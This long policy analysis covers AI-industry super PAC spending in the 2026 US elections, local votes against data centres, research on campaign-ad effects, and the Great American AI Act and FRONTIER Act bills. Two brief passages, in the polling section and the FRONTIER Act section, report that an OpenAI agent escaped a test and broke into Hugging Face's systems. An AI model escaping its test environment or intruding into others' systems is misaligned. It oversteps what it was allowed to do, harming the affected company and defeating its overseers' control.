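Some of the measures set zoning rules that would ban large data centres or severely restrict where companies could build them. Some challenged a council's decision to rezone a particular site. Others amended a city's charter, its basic local law, which makes a ban harder for a later council to undo. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its charter. So did ten Ohio cities and villages with help from the bipartisan group Conserve Ohio, and several of them passed their measures with more than 70% of the vote, according to Ruddock. Some of these towns were rejecting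 an existing project, and others acted in advance after seeing what had happened to their neighbours.

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to add an extra review to the approval process for industrial projects, including data centres. Some of those who voted no may still have disliked data centres.

Ruddock counts thirteen states instead of ten, perhaps because the longer list includes other kinds of local votes. In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, residents removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported it.

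The 40-to-1 result overstates how united the country is, because these measures mostly reach the ballot in places where many people are already upset. But in a national NBC News exit poll, 76% of voters also said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, and 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists electricity bills, land use and local control among voters' concerns.

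Those concerns differ from the ones that divide the two AI networks. None of the measures dealt with whether developers should report safety incidents or whether Congress should override state AI laws. Leading the Future had nonetheless linked itself to the subject of the measures by creating Building the Future only weeks before the vote.

Candidates for governor who had campaigned against the data-centre boom also won in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated Greg Abbott after promising to pause new data centres until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air quality and property rights. Abbott had also told the state's environmental regulator in September to stop issuing permits for data centres. Goldman Sachs estimated that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned US capacity.

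## Did the money change who won or how politicians behave?

Super PACs like to measure their success by their win rate, which depends heavily on the races they enter. By White's count, Fairshake won 84 of 92 races in 2026 (91%). It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones (56%). If each competitive race had been a coin toss, Fairshake would have had about a 40% chance of winning at least 10.

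### What a win rate measures

White uses a 2024 example to show how much picking favourites can raise a win rate. Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to Coinbase, endorsed 39 candidates, 32 of them incumbents. In forecasts, 27 of the 39 had at least a 90% chance of winning and another five had at least a 75% chance. Even if its endorsements had no effect, the group could expect about 28 wins, or 72%, using the lowest odds in each range and assuming the other seven candidates all lost.

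Counting races also gives a $150,000 ad purchase the same weight as a $64 million campaign. By election night, White's tracker had scored the primaries for 88 seats in which crypto or AI groups spent money. The groups got what they wanted in 80 of them, again 91%, but 28% of their money went to the losing side. Fairshake spent $58.6 million on the three competitive November races it lost. The crypto groups did better in competitive primaries, where $30.8 million of their $48.5 million backed winners, although they also spent $10.3 million unsuccessfully opposing Juliana Stratton in the Illinois Senate primary.

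The AI networks' races can be split similarly, but only roughly, because the Cook Political Report's ratings cover general elections. The table separates the close November races described in the previous section from all other races, including contested primaries. Outside those close races, the AI networks' figures are upper limits because they count every race without a known loss as a win.

| Network | Close November races | Everything else | All races |
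|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake | 1 of 4 | 83 of 88 (94%) | 84 of 92 (91%) |
| Leading the Future | 1 of 4 | At most 45 of 46 (98%) | At most 46 of 50 (92%) |
| Public First | 2 of 4 | At most 9 of 10 (90%) | At most 11 of 14 (79%) |

Leading the Future could therefore claim a win rate similar to Fairshake's, for much the same reason. Transformer's *Think Big* lists 16 Democrats supported by the group's Democratic arm, 11 of them sitting House members. Adam Kovacevich of the trade group Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg that AI groups mostly back incumbents, who overwhelmingly win.

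Public First looks worse in the table partly because it entered fewer races. Its record also depends on the date of the count. CNBC found in July that it had lost only one of 11 primaries, Alex Bores's in Manhattan, while Leading the Future had won 25 of 28, with two undecided. By December, Public First's recorded spending on Bores had reached $15 million, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC*, up from $13.2 million in Citation Needed's October count. That is more than the network spent on all its other candidates combined, counting the $7.9 million in Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC*. At least 64% of Public First's money went to candidates who lost in the primary or in November.

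At least a fifth of Leading the Future's money achieved nothing, but this figure depends on counting the Manhattan race as a success. Citation Needed marks a group's goal as achieved if a candidate it supported won or one it opposed lost. By that rule, the $8.2 million spent against Bores worked, even though the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same AI law. If the goal was to keep supporters of that law out of Congress, Leading the Future failed there, and the share rises to about 42%.

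### Why the losses prove little either

White wrote that November gave "a clearer answer" to whether voters were punishing heavy technology spending or the groups had picked strong opponents. The results are evidence against the claim that the industries' money is unbeatable, but much weaker evidence of a backlash against the money, because Republicans lost almost every close race.

Republicans without ads from AI super PACs lost too. Zach Nunn in Iowa and Mike Lawler in New York were incumbents in competitive House seats. Both received direct contributions from people in the AI industry, but Citation Needed recorded no super PAC spending by the industry in either race. Gioino (2026) reported in *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* that other rich donors also did badly. The candidate Elon Musk backed in Texas lost, as did the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick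 Jackson in their own races.

Judging the money by who lost can also mislead, because groups often spend most when a candidate is in trouble. Leading the Future's data-centre committee, Building the Future, put its entire $2.51 million into Darline Graham's Senate race in South Carolina, according to Transformer's *Building the Future*. She lost, so the committee's win rate is zero. But it entered in mid-October, when the race was already close, and she might have lost by more without it. For the same reason, simply comparing candidates with and without AI money could make useful ads look harmful.

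The ideal way to measure the effect of AI ads in South Carolina would be to compare the race with an identical one without them. A group could approximate this by randomly choosing which television markets see its ads first, or by withholding its mailers from a random tenth of households, and comparing how the two sets of voters respond. The group would lose little, since it would still reach most of the voters it wanted. Neither AI network has published results from such a test.

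Without an experiment, researchers could measure how far Republicans backed by AI industry money ran behind their party's usual vote, and compare them with similar Republicans who had no such backing. This would remove much of the effect of the national swing, but the comparison would still be biased because the groups chose which candidates to support. A small difference would therefore be weak evidence that the money affected the vote.

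### What experiments find about political advertising

Political scientists have run many experiments of this kind for other campaigns. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments, nine of them their own, in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*. Campaigns chose at random which voters to contact, mostly by mail, by phone or at the door. The best estimate was that contact had, on average, no effect on whom people voted for in a general election. Contact well before election day sometimes changed people's minds, but the change had usually faded by the time they voted.

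Very few of those experiments tested television. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, by John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw (2022), instead used data from elections between 2000 and 2018. It compared neighbouring counties in different television markets, where similar voters saw different numbers of ads, and tracked the same counties over time. It found that ads won votes, mainly by persuasion rather than by raising turnout, and that the effects were much larger in races for lower offices than in presidential races.

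Advertising effects can matter and still be small. *Political Advertising and Election Results*, by Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti (2018), makes a similar comparison of counties for the presidential elections from 2004 to 2012. A large advertising advantage, one standard deviation above the average, widened a candidate's margin by about half a percentage point. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver*, by Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020), reports 59 survey experiments that tested 49 ads, mostly from the 2016 presidential campaign, on about 34,000 people. Seeing an ad moved opinions of the candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The effect on voting intentions was 0.7 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero.

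Newer work suggests that campaigns can do somewhat better by testing their ads first. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt et al., 2024) analysed 146 experiments campaigns had run on 617 ads, with over 500,000 respondents. Some ads persuaded noticeably more people than others, but the usual theories about what makes an ad work were poor at predicting which ones. A well-funded group gains more from testing than a poorly funded campaign would, because it can test a dozen versions and broadcast the best one widely.

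None of these studies is a close match for a House primary. There are good reasons to expect larger effects there:

- Every candidate belongs to the same party, so voters can't fall back on the party label. Kalla and Broockman did find persuasive effects in primaries.
- Voters often know almost nothing about the candidates. In another pair of experiments, during the 2020 presidential campaign, Broockman and Kalla found that messages about Joe Biden changed more minds than messages about Donald Trump, whom voters already knew very well.

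The timing of the ads also matters. In 2006, Texas governor Rick Perry's campaign let Alan Gerber and colleagues randomize when and how heavily it advertised in different television markets. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011) reports strong effects on voters' preferences that had mostly disappeared after about a week. A network that advertises until the last day can avoid much of that loss, unless its opponents do the same.

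Among the races the AI networks entered, their money probably had the best chance of changing the winner in the Durham primary. Public First spent $1.6 million on Valerie Foushee, much of it near the end, and she won by 1,202 votes. She would have lost if just over 600 of her voters, about 0.5% of the total, had switched to Nida Allam. Spending could plausibly have that much effect in a primary. But many voters already knew Foushee, the incumbent, so the money may not have decided the race.

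In Manhattan, about two in every hundred voters would have had to switch from Lasher to Bores, which is harder for ads to achieve but not impossible in a primary. In South Carolina, Graham needed a similar shift in a general election, where most people vote for their party, and the research gives little reason to think more ads could have produced it.

### The money as a warning

Another view is that the ads are aimed mainly at other politicians. White and Kovacevich both think the groups are partly trying to warn these politicians. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that Public First also promises to support politicians who lead a push for AI rules.

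A threat of this kind may leave few traces in spending records. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan, 2013) models an interest group that can threaten to give a large sum to a politician's opponent if the politician refuses its request. If the politician gives in, the group doesn't have to spend the money. A group can therefore have a lot of influence while visibly spending little, and its reserves may matter as much as its ads. Leading the Future ended the cycle with just over $20 million in the bank, according to Stan.

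The threat works only if lawmakers believe it, though. In 2024 Brian Armstrong, Coinbase's chief executive, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". White argues that Sherrod Brown's return to the Senate has given lawmakers much less reason to fear Fairshake. She is probably right that the group's reputation has suffered, but it can still frighten lawmakers when it loses. Brown had to overcome more than $64 million of crypto money, and most senators would rather avoid that even if they expected to win.

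#### Did lawmakers change their positions?

Crypto offers better evidence that money changes how politicians behave. Both Senate candidates in Nevada added pro-crypto language to their websites in 2024, and Brown softened his position on crypto before he ran again. These changes could have other explanations, such as the candidates wanting votes from people who own crypto.

There seems to be no documented case of a member of Congress abandoning a position on AI because of either network. Jesse Jackson Jr. published an article on the benefits of AI in Chicago shortly before Leading the Future began supporting him. He may have written it to attract the money, but he may also have believed it. New York's governor weakened the RAISE Act after technology companies spent heavily on lobbying, a different kind of pressure that existed long before the super PACs.

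There is more evidence that the spending did not stop politicians from opposing the industry. After the June primaries, Axios wrote that candidates who wanted AI safety rules were "far from silenced". Lasher had watched Leading the Future spend millions against Bores and still promised to pursue the same agenda. In Utah, Doug Fiefia kept criticising AI super PACs and won. Texas Governor Greg Abbott, who later lost his election, moved away from the industry in September by telling regulators to stop issuing permits for data centres.

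Leading the Future also made its message less clear by supporting Nathaniel Moran, who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, and Yvette Clarke, who had proposed new rules for AI in housing and employment. A member of Congress could reasonably conclude from those two cases that supporting regulation is safe as long as someone else leads the effort.

Public First further weakened the warning to state legislators who might regulate AI. In the Manhattan race, Bores, who had sponsored an AI law, faced about $8 million in spending against him but had more than twice as much spent in his favour. He still lost, so his example gives other legislators little encouragement to sponsor similar laws. But they could hope for substantial financial support, whereas a crypto critic in 2024 could expect attacks from Fairshake and no comparable help from a rival crypto group.

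Successful deterrence would be very hard to observe, because a legislator who decides not to introduce an AI bill does not usually announce it. One way to look for the effect would be to compare state legislators who plan to run for Congress with colleagues who don't, and see whether the first group sponsored fewer AI bills after the attacks on Bores began. If the two groups behaved alike, that would be some evidence against the deterrence theory, at least for state laws.

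In an article on Encode's website, Brad Carson, who leads Public First Action, called Bores's loss "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory" for the wider AI safety lobby. Carson said that pressure from Public First's super PACs had led OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future. OpenAI did so in June, during the most expensive weeks of the Manhattan race, which is consistent with his claim. But OpenAI employees were also objecting to Greg Brockman's gift, and Carson had an obvious reason to claim credit after an expensive loss. The two explanations may overlap, since the ads against Bores helped make the gift embarrassing.

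The same article notes that the White House had taken more interest in regulating the most advanced models since November 2025. This change of position by some of the most powerful people in the debate went against what Leading the Future wanted. It is weak evidence that Public First's spending worked, because there were many other reasons for the change, including how quickly the models were improving. It is better evidence that Leading the Future's spending did not stop politicians from moving towards regulation.

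### Who is in the room

Michael Beckel, who works on money in politics at Issue One, told NPR in the June report carried by Michigan Public that the spending "really helps shape who is at the table" when lawmakers write new legislation. This is a more modest theory than deterrence because it doesn't require lawmakers to change their minds or fear losing their seats. Donors only need lawmakers to hear them first on questions that few members of Congress understand well.

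*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment in which a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with local supporters. The group told a randomly chosen set of offices that the attendees were donors and told the rest only that they were constituents. Senior officials were three to four times more likely to attend when their office had been told the attendees were donors. The supporters had given to campaigns, not to a super PAC, and the experiment didn't measure how members voted. Still, an office that makes time for ordinary donors would probably make time for a network that had spent $500,000 on the member's last race.

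Spending on safe seats makes sense if the goal is access. The 11 sitting Democrats on Think Big's list received about $5.9 million in support, or roughly $540,000 each. Most of them could expect to be in Congress when it next took up AI legislation, and some would have enough seniority to affect the text. In that case, the win rate matters because it shows how many members have a reason to return the network's calls, though it doesn't show that they would have refused those calls without the money.

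AI companies also gain access to politicians through lobbying. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.56 million on lobbying, more than four times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $1.02 million, nearly twice as much, according to Issue One's figures in the NPR report. A technology company with useful expertise in AI would get meetings even if its executives and investors had never funded a super PAC, so it would be very hard to separate the access that the ads bought from the access that lobbying and expertise would have provided anyway. The Campaign Legal Center argues that industries that spend like this "tend to get the policies they bought and paid for", but an industry can also get a policy because lawmakers already agreed with it.

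### How much voters cared about AI

Voters can dislike AI without voting on it. Rogelberg reports that 57% of voters in a March 2026 NBC News poll said the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. But when Blue Rose Research, the firm of the Democratic pollster David Shor, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, AI ranked 29th in importance, though it had risen more than any other issue. Kovacevich concluded in June that he was "not convinced that AI is a top priority for voters".

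A Gallup poll cited by the Campaign Legal Center in September found continued opposition, with 70% of Americans against building AI data centres in their area, mainly out of concern for the environment and quality of life. In the NBC News exit poll in November, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

Some of this large apparent rise from 29th place is probably real, after months of ads about data centres and a summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. But the two polls measured different things. Blue Rose's poll ranked issues against one another, while a voter in the exit poll could call AI a major factor and say the same of the cost of living, health care and the war. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, which raise electricity bills and use land whether or not anyone regulates the AI models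 they run. Repeating Blue Rose's ranking after the election would give a better measure of how much had changed.

Chow wrote that opposition to data centres had helped to shape key races. The exit poll makes this plausible but doesn't show how many people would have voted differently if the subject had never come up. Democrats who were angry about a local data centre, for example, were usually going to vote for the Democrat anyway.

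How closely voters follow an issue also affects what money can achieve in Congress. Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of rules on corporate takeovers in four countries, that business gets its way most easily on subjects the public ignores. Stablecoin rules got little public attention in 2025, and the crypto industry got its law. Voters no longer ignore AI, partly because the super PACs' own spending made it more visible to them, as Axios noted in June. They may still overlook preemption, though. Someone who votes to keep a data centre out of town may not notice whether Washington or the state decides how quickly an AI company must report an accident.

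## June to December 2026: the AI bills before Congress

On 4 June 2026, 19 days before the Manhattan primary, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more members of each party joined them. Both networks were spending money to influence this kind of law. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) described the draft as the best chance yet for significant federal action on AI.

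Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium, which would have overridden state AI laws without replacing them. He now accepted federal duties for the leading developers, and Trahan, who wanted more oversight, accepted a ban on some state laws. LawAI, a legal research group, called the result a true compromise, meaning one that everyone hates.

### Which state laws the draft would have frozen

For three years, the draft would have overridden any state or local law that specifically targets the development of AI models. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) gives two Californian examples. AB 2013 makes developers of every size publish summaries of their training data. The draft would have replaced it with reporting duties for frontier developers, which build the most advanced models. SB 942 makes AI companies with more than a million monthly users watermark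 the images, audio and video their systems generate. The draft would have overridden part of that law and had a federal agency write voluntary standards instead.

States could have kept their laws on how people and companies use or deploy AI, as well as general laws on subjects such as civil rights, labour, copyright, privacy and child sexual abuse material. People could still have sued over defective products.

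Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the main state laws on AI safety: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which legislators there had passed in May. But the text makes no distinction between federalizing a law and preempting it, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Washington Examiner wrote that the draft would not override the Illinois law, which seems inconsistent with the statement from Trahan's office.

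New York's RAISE Act gives a company 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. The bipartisan federal draft allowed 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident put someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. In other ways the draft was stricter than New York's law, with fines of up to $1 million a day and the outside audits and whistleblower protections that Alex Bores and his co-sponsor had lost in Albany. The draft therefore contained much of what Leading the Future disliked in Bores's original bill, while the network was still paying for ads against him.

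### What developers would have had to do

Most of the duties would have applied to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. Each of these companies would have had to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The framework would also have had to cover the company's internal use of its models and the security of model weights, the files needed to copy a model.

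Each company would then have hired an "independent verification organization", a federally licensed private auditor. The auditor would have checked whether the company followed its own framework and whether the framework was good enough. New York's final law has no such check.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would have licensed the auditors and received their reports. The draft authorized $100 million a year for the center, up from $15 million. The US attorney general and any state attorney general who opted into the system could have sued companies that broke the rules. But the federal government could have halted a state's lawsuit by filing its own, the Washington Examiner reported.

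Companies would have chosen and paid their own auditors, giving auditors a reason to be lenient. The center could have revoked an auditor's licence for a serious lack of independence, but the draft protected auditors from lawsuits over losses caused by models they had audited. This protection might have attracted more firms to a new and risky business, but it would also have removed one of their main reasons to be careful.

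### Who objected

Most of the opposition was to preemption. More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states, led by a Massachusetts Democrat and an Ohio Republican, signed a letter against it, according to MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI*. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter". The House Democrats' commission on AI also rejected the draft, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

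A coalition of advocacy groups called the ban on state regulation "the heart of this proposal" and the rest "wrapping" (Demand Progress, *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, 2026). It accepted that parts of the draft were worthwhile but said Congress could pass those parts at any time. Congress could have done so in principle, but Republican leaders wanted preemption, and a bill without it would have been much less likely to pass a Republican House.

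The leaders of the American Federation of Teachers and a flight attendants' union gave the draft a "hard no", although it would have required employers to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft gave up state laws that protect children, consumers and civil rights, including laws not yet written, "for nothing in return". But the draft expressly preserved many of those laws, and it also required audits.

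Haworth's better argument was that technology companies could shape enforcement through the courts. If a state required companies to train chatbots not to encourage self-harm, a company could argue that this was a rule about how it develops a model, and the draft would have forbidden such rules. The state could answer that the rule governed a product in use, which the draft allowed. Judges would have had to decide many such cases, and some of the draft's critics told Roll Call that the ban would reach further in practice than its wording suggested.

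Industry groups had milder complaints. TechNet, which represents technology executives, hoped the draft would advance the debate about national rules but did not endorse it. NetChoice, another trade group, said the "aggressive auditing regime" put trade secrets at risk. Public Citizen, by contrast, worried that the government would not have enough staff to enforce the rules.

### Where the two networks stood

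Brad Carson, who heads Public First Action, called overriding state laws a "generational mistake". He was speaking as president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a separate advocacy group. Days before the draft came out, that group had started an ad campaign in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

Carson objected to the terms of this preemption, not to preemption in general. The federal plan from his group, ARI, includes narrow preemption with conditions attached. It also proposes that the government check AI systems itself at first, because an independent market of private auditors does not yet exist. This differs substantially from the draft, which relied on private auditors from the start.

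The draft only partly matched Leading the Future's general aims. It offered a single national standard for developing models, but only for three years, and the audits might count as rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", which the network says it opposes. Josh Vlasto told CNBC in July that it was "so important that we do this now and urgently", but he was talking about national regulation in general. The network's spending in favour of a "national framework" therefore does not show whether it would accept this draft.

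LawAI took a position close to Carson's. It wrote that Congress should not pass the draft as it stood, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". The sponsors made both changes in their next version.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and the same four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Two days earlier, OpenAI had admitted that one of its agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) quotes Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, who cited the escape as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives the bill's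 number as H.R. 9925.

It divides developers into three tiers, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the bill:

- Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must publish a report on the model and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
- A company that also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development must publish a safety framework, follow it and undergo an independent audit every year.
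- A company with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending must also let a licensed auditor assess continuously whether its safeguards are adequate.

The top tier would cover roughly five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Its author had complained that under the June draft a well-funded laboratory with no revenue could train a frontier model and have almost no obligations. The new bill partly fixes this by requiring such a laboratory to report on its models and any incidents, but the laboratory would still be exempt from the audits until its revenue passed $50 million.

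The bill's biggest addition is an emergency power. An auditor that decides a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then order the company to stop developing, releasing or even internally using the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding of danger. A company that disobeyed could face fines of $10 million per violation per day, and criminal charges if it disobeyed wilfully. Companies could challenge an order at a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify it, and then in federal court.

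This power is close to the one New York's lawmakers gave up when they dropped their ban on releasing dangerous models, although a political appointee would have to be willing to use it. Other parts of the bill are more lenient. Auditors would judge safeguards by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass even if it was still considerably dangerous. The new federal regulator could raise the thresholds for coverage, but the sponsors' summary mentions no power to lower them if companies learned to build dangerous models with less computing power.

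| | New York's RAISE Act | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has most of the duties | Companies with over $500 million in annual revenue | Companies with over $500 million in annual revenue | Companies with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending |
| Outside audits | No | Yes | Yes, with continuous assessment for the largest |
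| Who enforces it | New York's attorney general | US attorney general and states that opt in | US attorney general and states that opt in |
| Ordinary fines | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Emergency order to stop a model | No | No | Yes |
| State laws overridden | None | Those on developing AI models, for three years | Those on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |

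The preemption clause became narrower, covering only three areas in which states could not place new obligations on AI developers: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. California could probably have kept its rule on training-data summaries, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. The bill also expressly protects state laws on minors, a subject on which the 2025 moratorium had met strong resistance.

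The RAISE Act would fare no better than before, because the summary lists it, along with the California and Illinois laws, as a target of the preemption clause. The summary mentions no expiry date, whereas the June draft's preemption would have ended after three years. A state that wanted to regulate chatbots or watermarks would prefer the FRONTIER Act, but one that wanted its own rules on the most dangerous models might prefer the June draft and wait three years.

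Scott Peters, a California Democrat, credited the changes to "input from researchers, experts, and civil society advocates". Carson's ads against preemption may have helped too, though LawAI and many others had asked for much the same thing.

### The other bills and the missed deadline

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, introduced a competing bill, the Secure AI Development Act, on 21 July. It would set up a framework for testing frontier models before companies deploy them, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US tech policy roundup* (2026). This goes further on timing than the House's FRONTIER Act, which would let a company release a model as soon as it has published its own report on it.

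Obernolte and Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who co-chairs his party's AI commission, also had a package based on the work of the earlier House AI task force. PYMNTS (2026) called it "something of a placeholder" until the next Congress, because several committees would have to approve different parts of it and some parts could clash with White House priorities. Lieu also wanted federal law to require a "kill switch" for AI systems, and repeated the call after an Anthropic researcher resigned in September, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. In the Senate that month, Democrat Amy Klobuchar discussed a bipartisan safety bill with Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune.

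The most obvious obstacle was time, since Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill just before Congress's summer break in an election year. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat among its sponsors, called the situation "a four-alarm fire". *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that he wanted a committee to amend and vote on the bill in September, with new language on keeping models contained. But on 28 September, as the Senate began its last week before the election, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure with a plausible chance was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

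More time might not have been enough to pass a federal law, because the parties wanted different things from it. Republican leaders insisted on overriding state laws. Many Democrats would accept that only in return for strong federal rules, which the White House did not want. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), the administration had been sceptical of any strict requirements on companies, and President Trump's executive order in June had set up only voluntary reviews of new models.

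An opinion piece in Fortune in August argued that Washington was getting closer to a federal framework every day. The proposals had indeed become more detailed and less one-sided since the moratorium, but states kept passing their own laws. In September California's governor signed a law setting up a register of AI auditors by 2029, IAPP reported. Companies have more reason to want a federal law each time a state passes its own, but the state's members of Congress then have that law to defend.

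### Lobbying

Super PAC ads could help decide who voted on these bills, but they didn't address details such as how many computing operations should make a model "frontier". Companies influence those details by lobbying, which costs them far less than the ads. Anthropic and OpenAI together spent about $2.6 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026. Leading the Future spent more than three times that just to oppose Bores.

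The changes between June and July show why the details are worth lobbying over. The sponsors changed which companies would have to pay for audits by replacing a revenue test with one based mainly on spending. They also narrowed the preemption clause, changing which state laws those companies would still have to obey. Neither change depended on an election result. Outsiders can see what the companies spent on lobbying, but not which of these changes they asked for.

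### The Congress that meets in January

The FRONTIER Act and every other unfinished bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers and choose which bills get a vote. But they will need Republican votes to get most bills through the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever they pass.

*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicts that the midterms will not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Investors seem to have expected something similar, since technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote.

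The parties will probably still need a deal, but its terms are likely to change. Republicans still want preemption, so Democrats can ask for more in exchange. Democrats may also prefer a federal floor to the ceilings in both of Obernolte and Trahan's bills. Lieu told CNBC that many Democrats had recently backed a children's online safety bill that treated its federal privacy standard as a floor. A floor would do little for companies that want a single set of rules, because they would still have to comply with the strictest states' laws.

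Obernolte and Trahan both sit on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Trahan will now be in the majority. So will Yvette Clarke of New York, whom Leading the Future's Democratic arm endorsed, if she keeps her seat on the committee. Clarke has made her own proposals for regulating AI, which is odd for a candidate the network supported. Valerie Foushee, whom Public First helped in Durham, has been on the House Science Committee, which also deals with AI. Leading the Future also helped Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican behind the AI Kill Switch Act.

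Several of the new members have reasons to protect state laws or to want stronger federal ones:

- Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had help from You Can Push Back and Public First, sponsored his state's law on AI discrimination.
- Micah Lasher, who won the Manhattan nomination in a district that Democrats almost never lose, co-sponsored the RAISE Act, which both House bills would override.
- Abdul El-Sayed, the new senator from Michigan, wants a cabinet-level AI agency and a ban on superintelligence, neither of which is in the FRONTIER Act.
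- Annie Andrews won her Senate seat in South Carolina against the candidate on whom Leading the Future spent the most in November, and owes the network nothing.

Newcomers rarely write major laws, so the sitting members on the relevant committees will probably matter more at first.

In July CNBC reported that Congress was unlikely to pass an AI law in 2026 because so few working days remained, but that both parties would keep working on one. Carson was then planning for Public First to spend in 50 to 60 races, but by late October it had entered 14. With just over $20 million left, Leading the Future can remind members that it could return in the 2028 primaries. But it needs Congress to act, and the states will keep passing AI laws until Congress does. Public First can reject a weak federal bill, because if nothing passes, the RAISE Act takes effect in New York on 1 January as planned.
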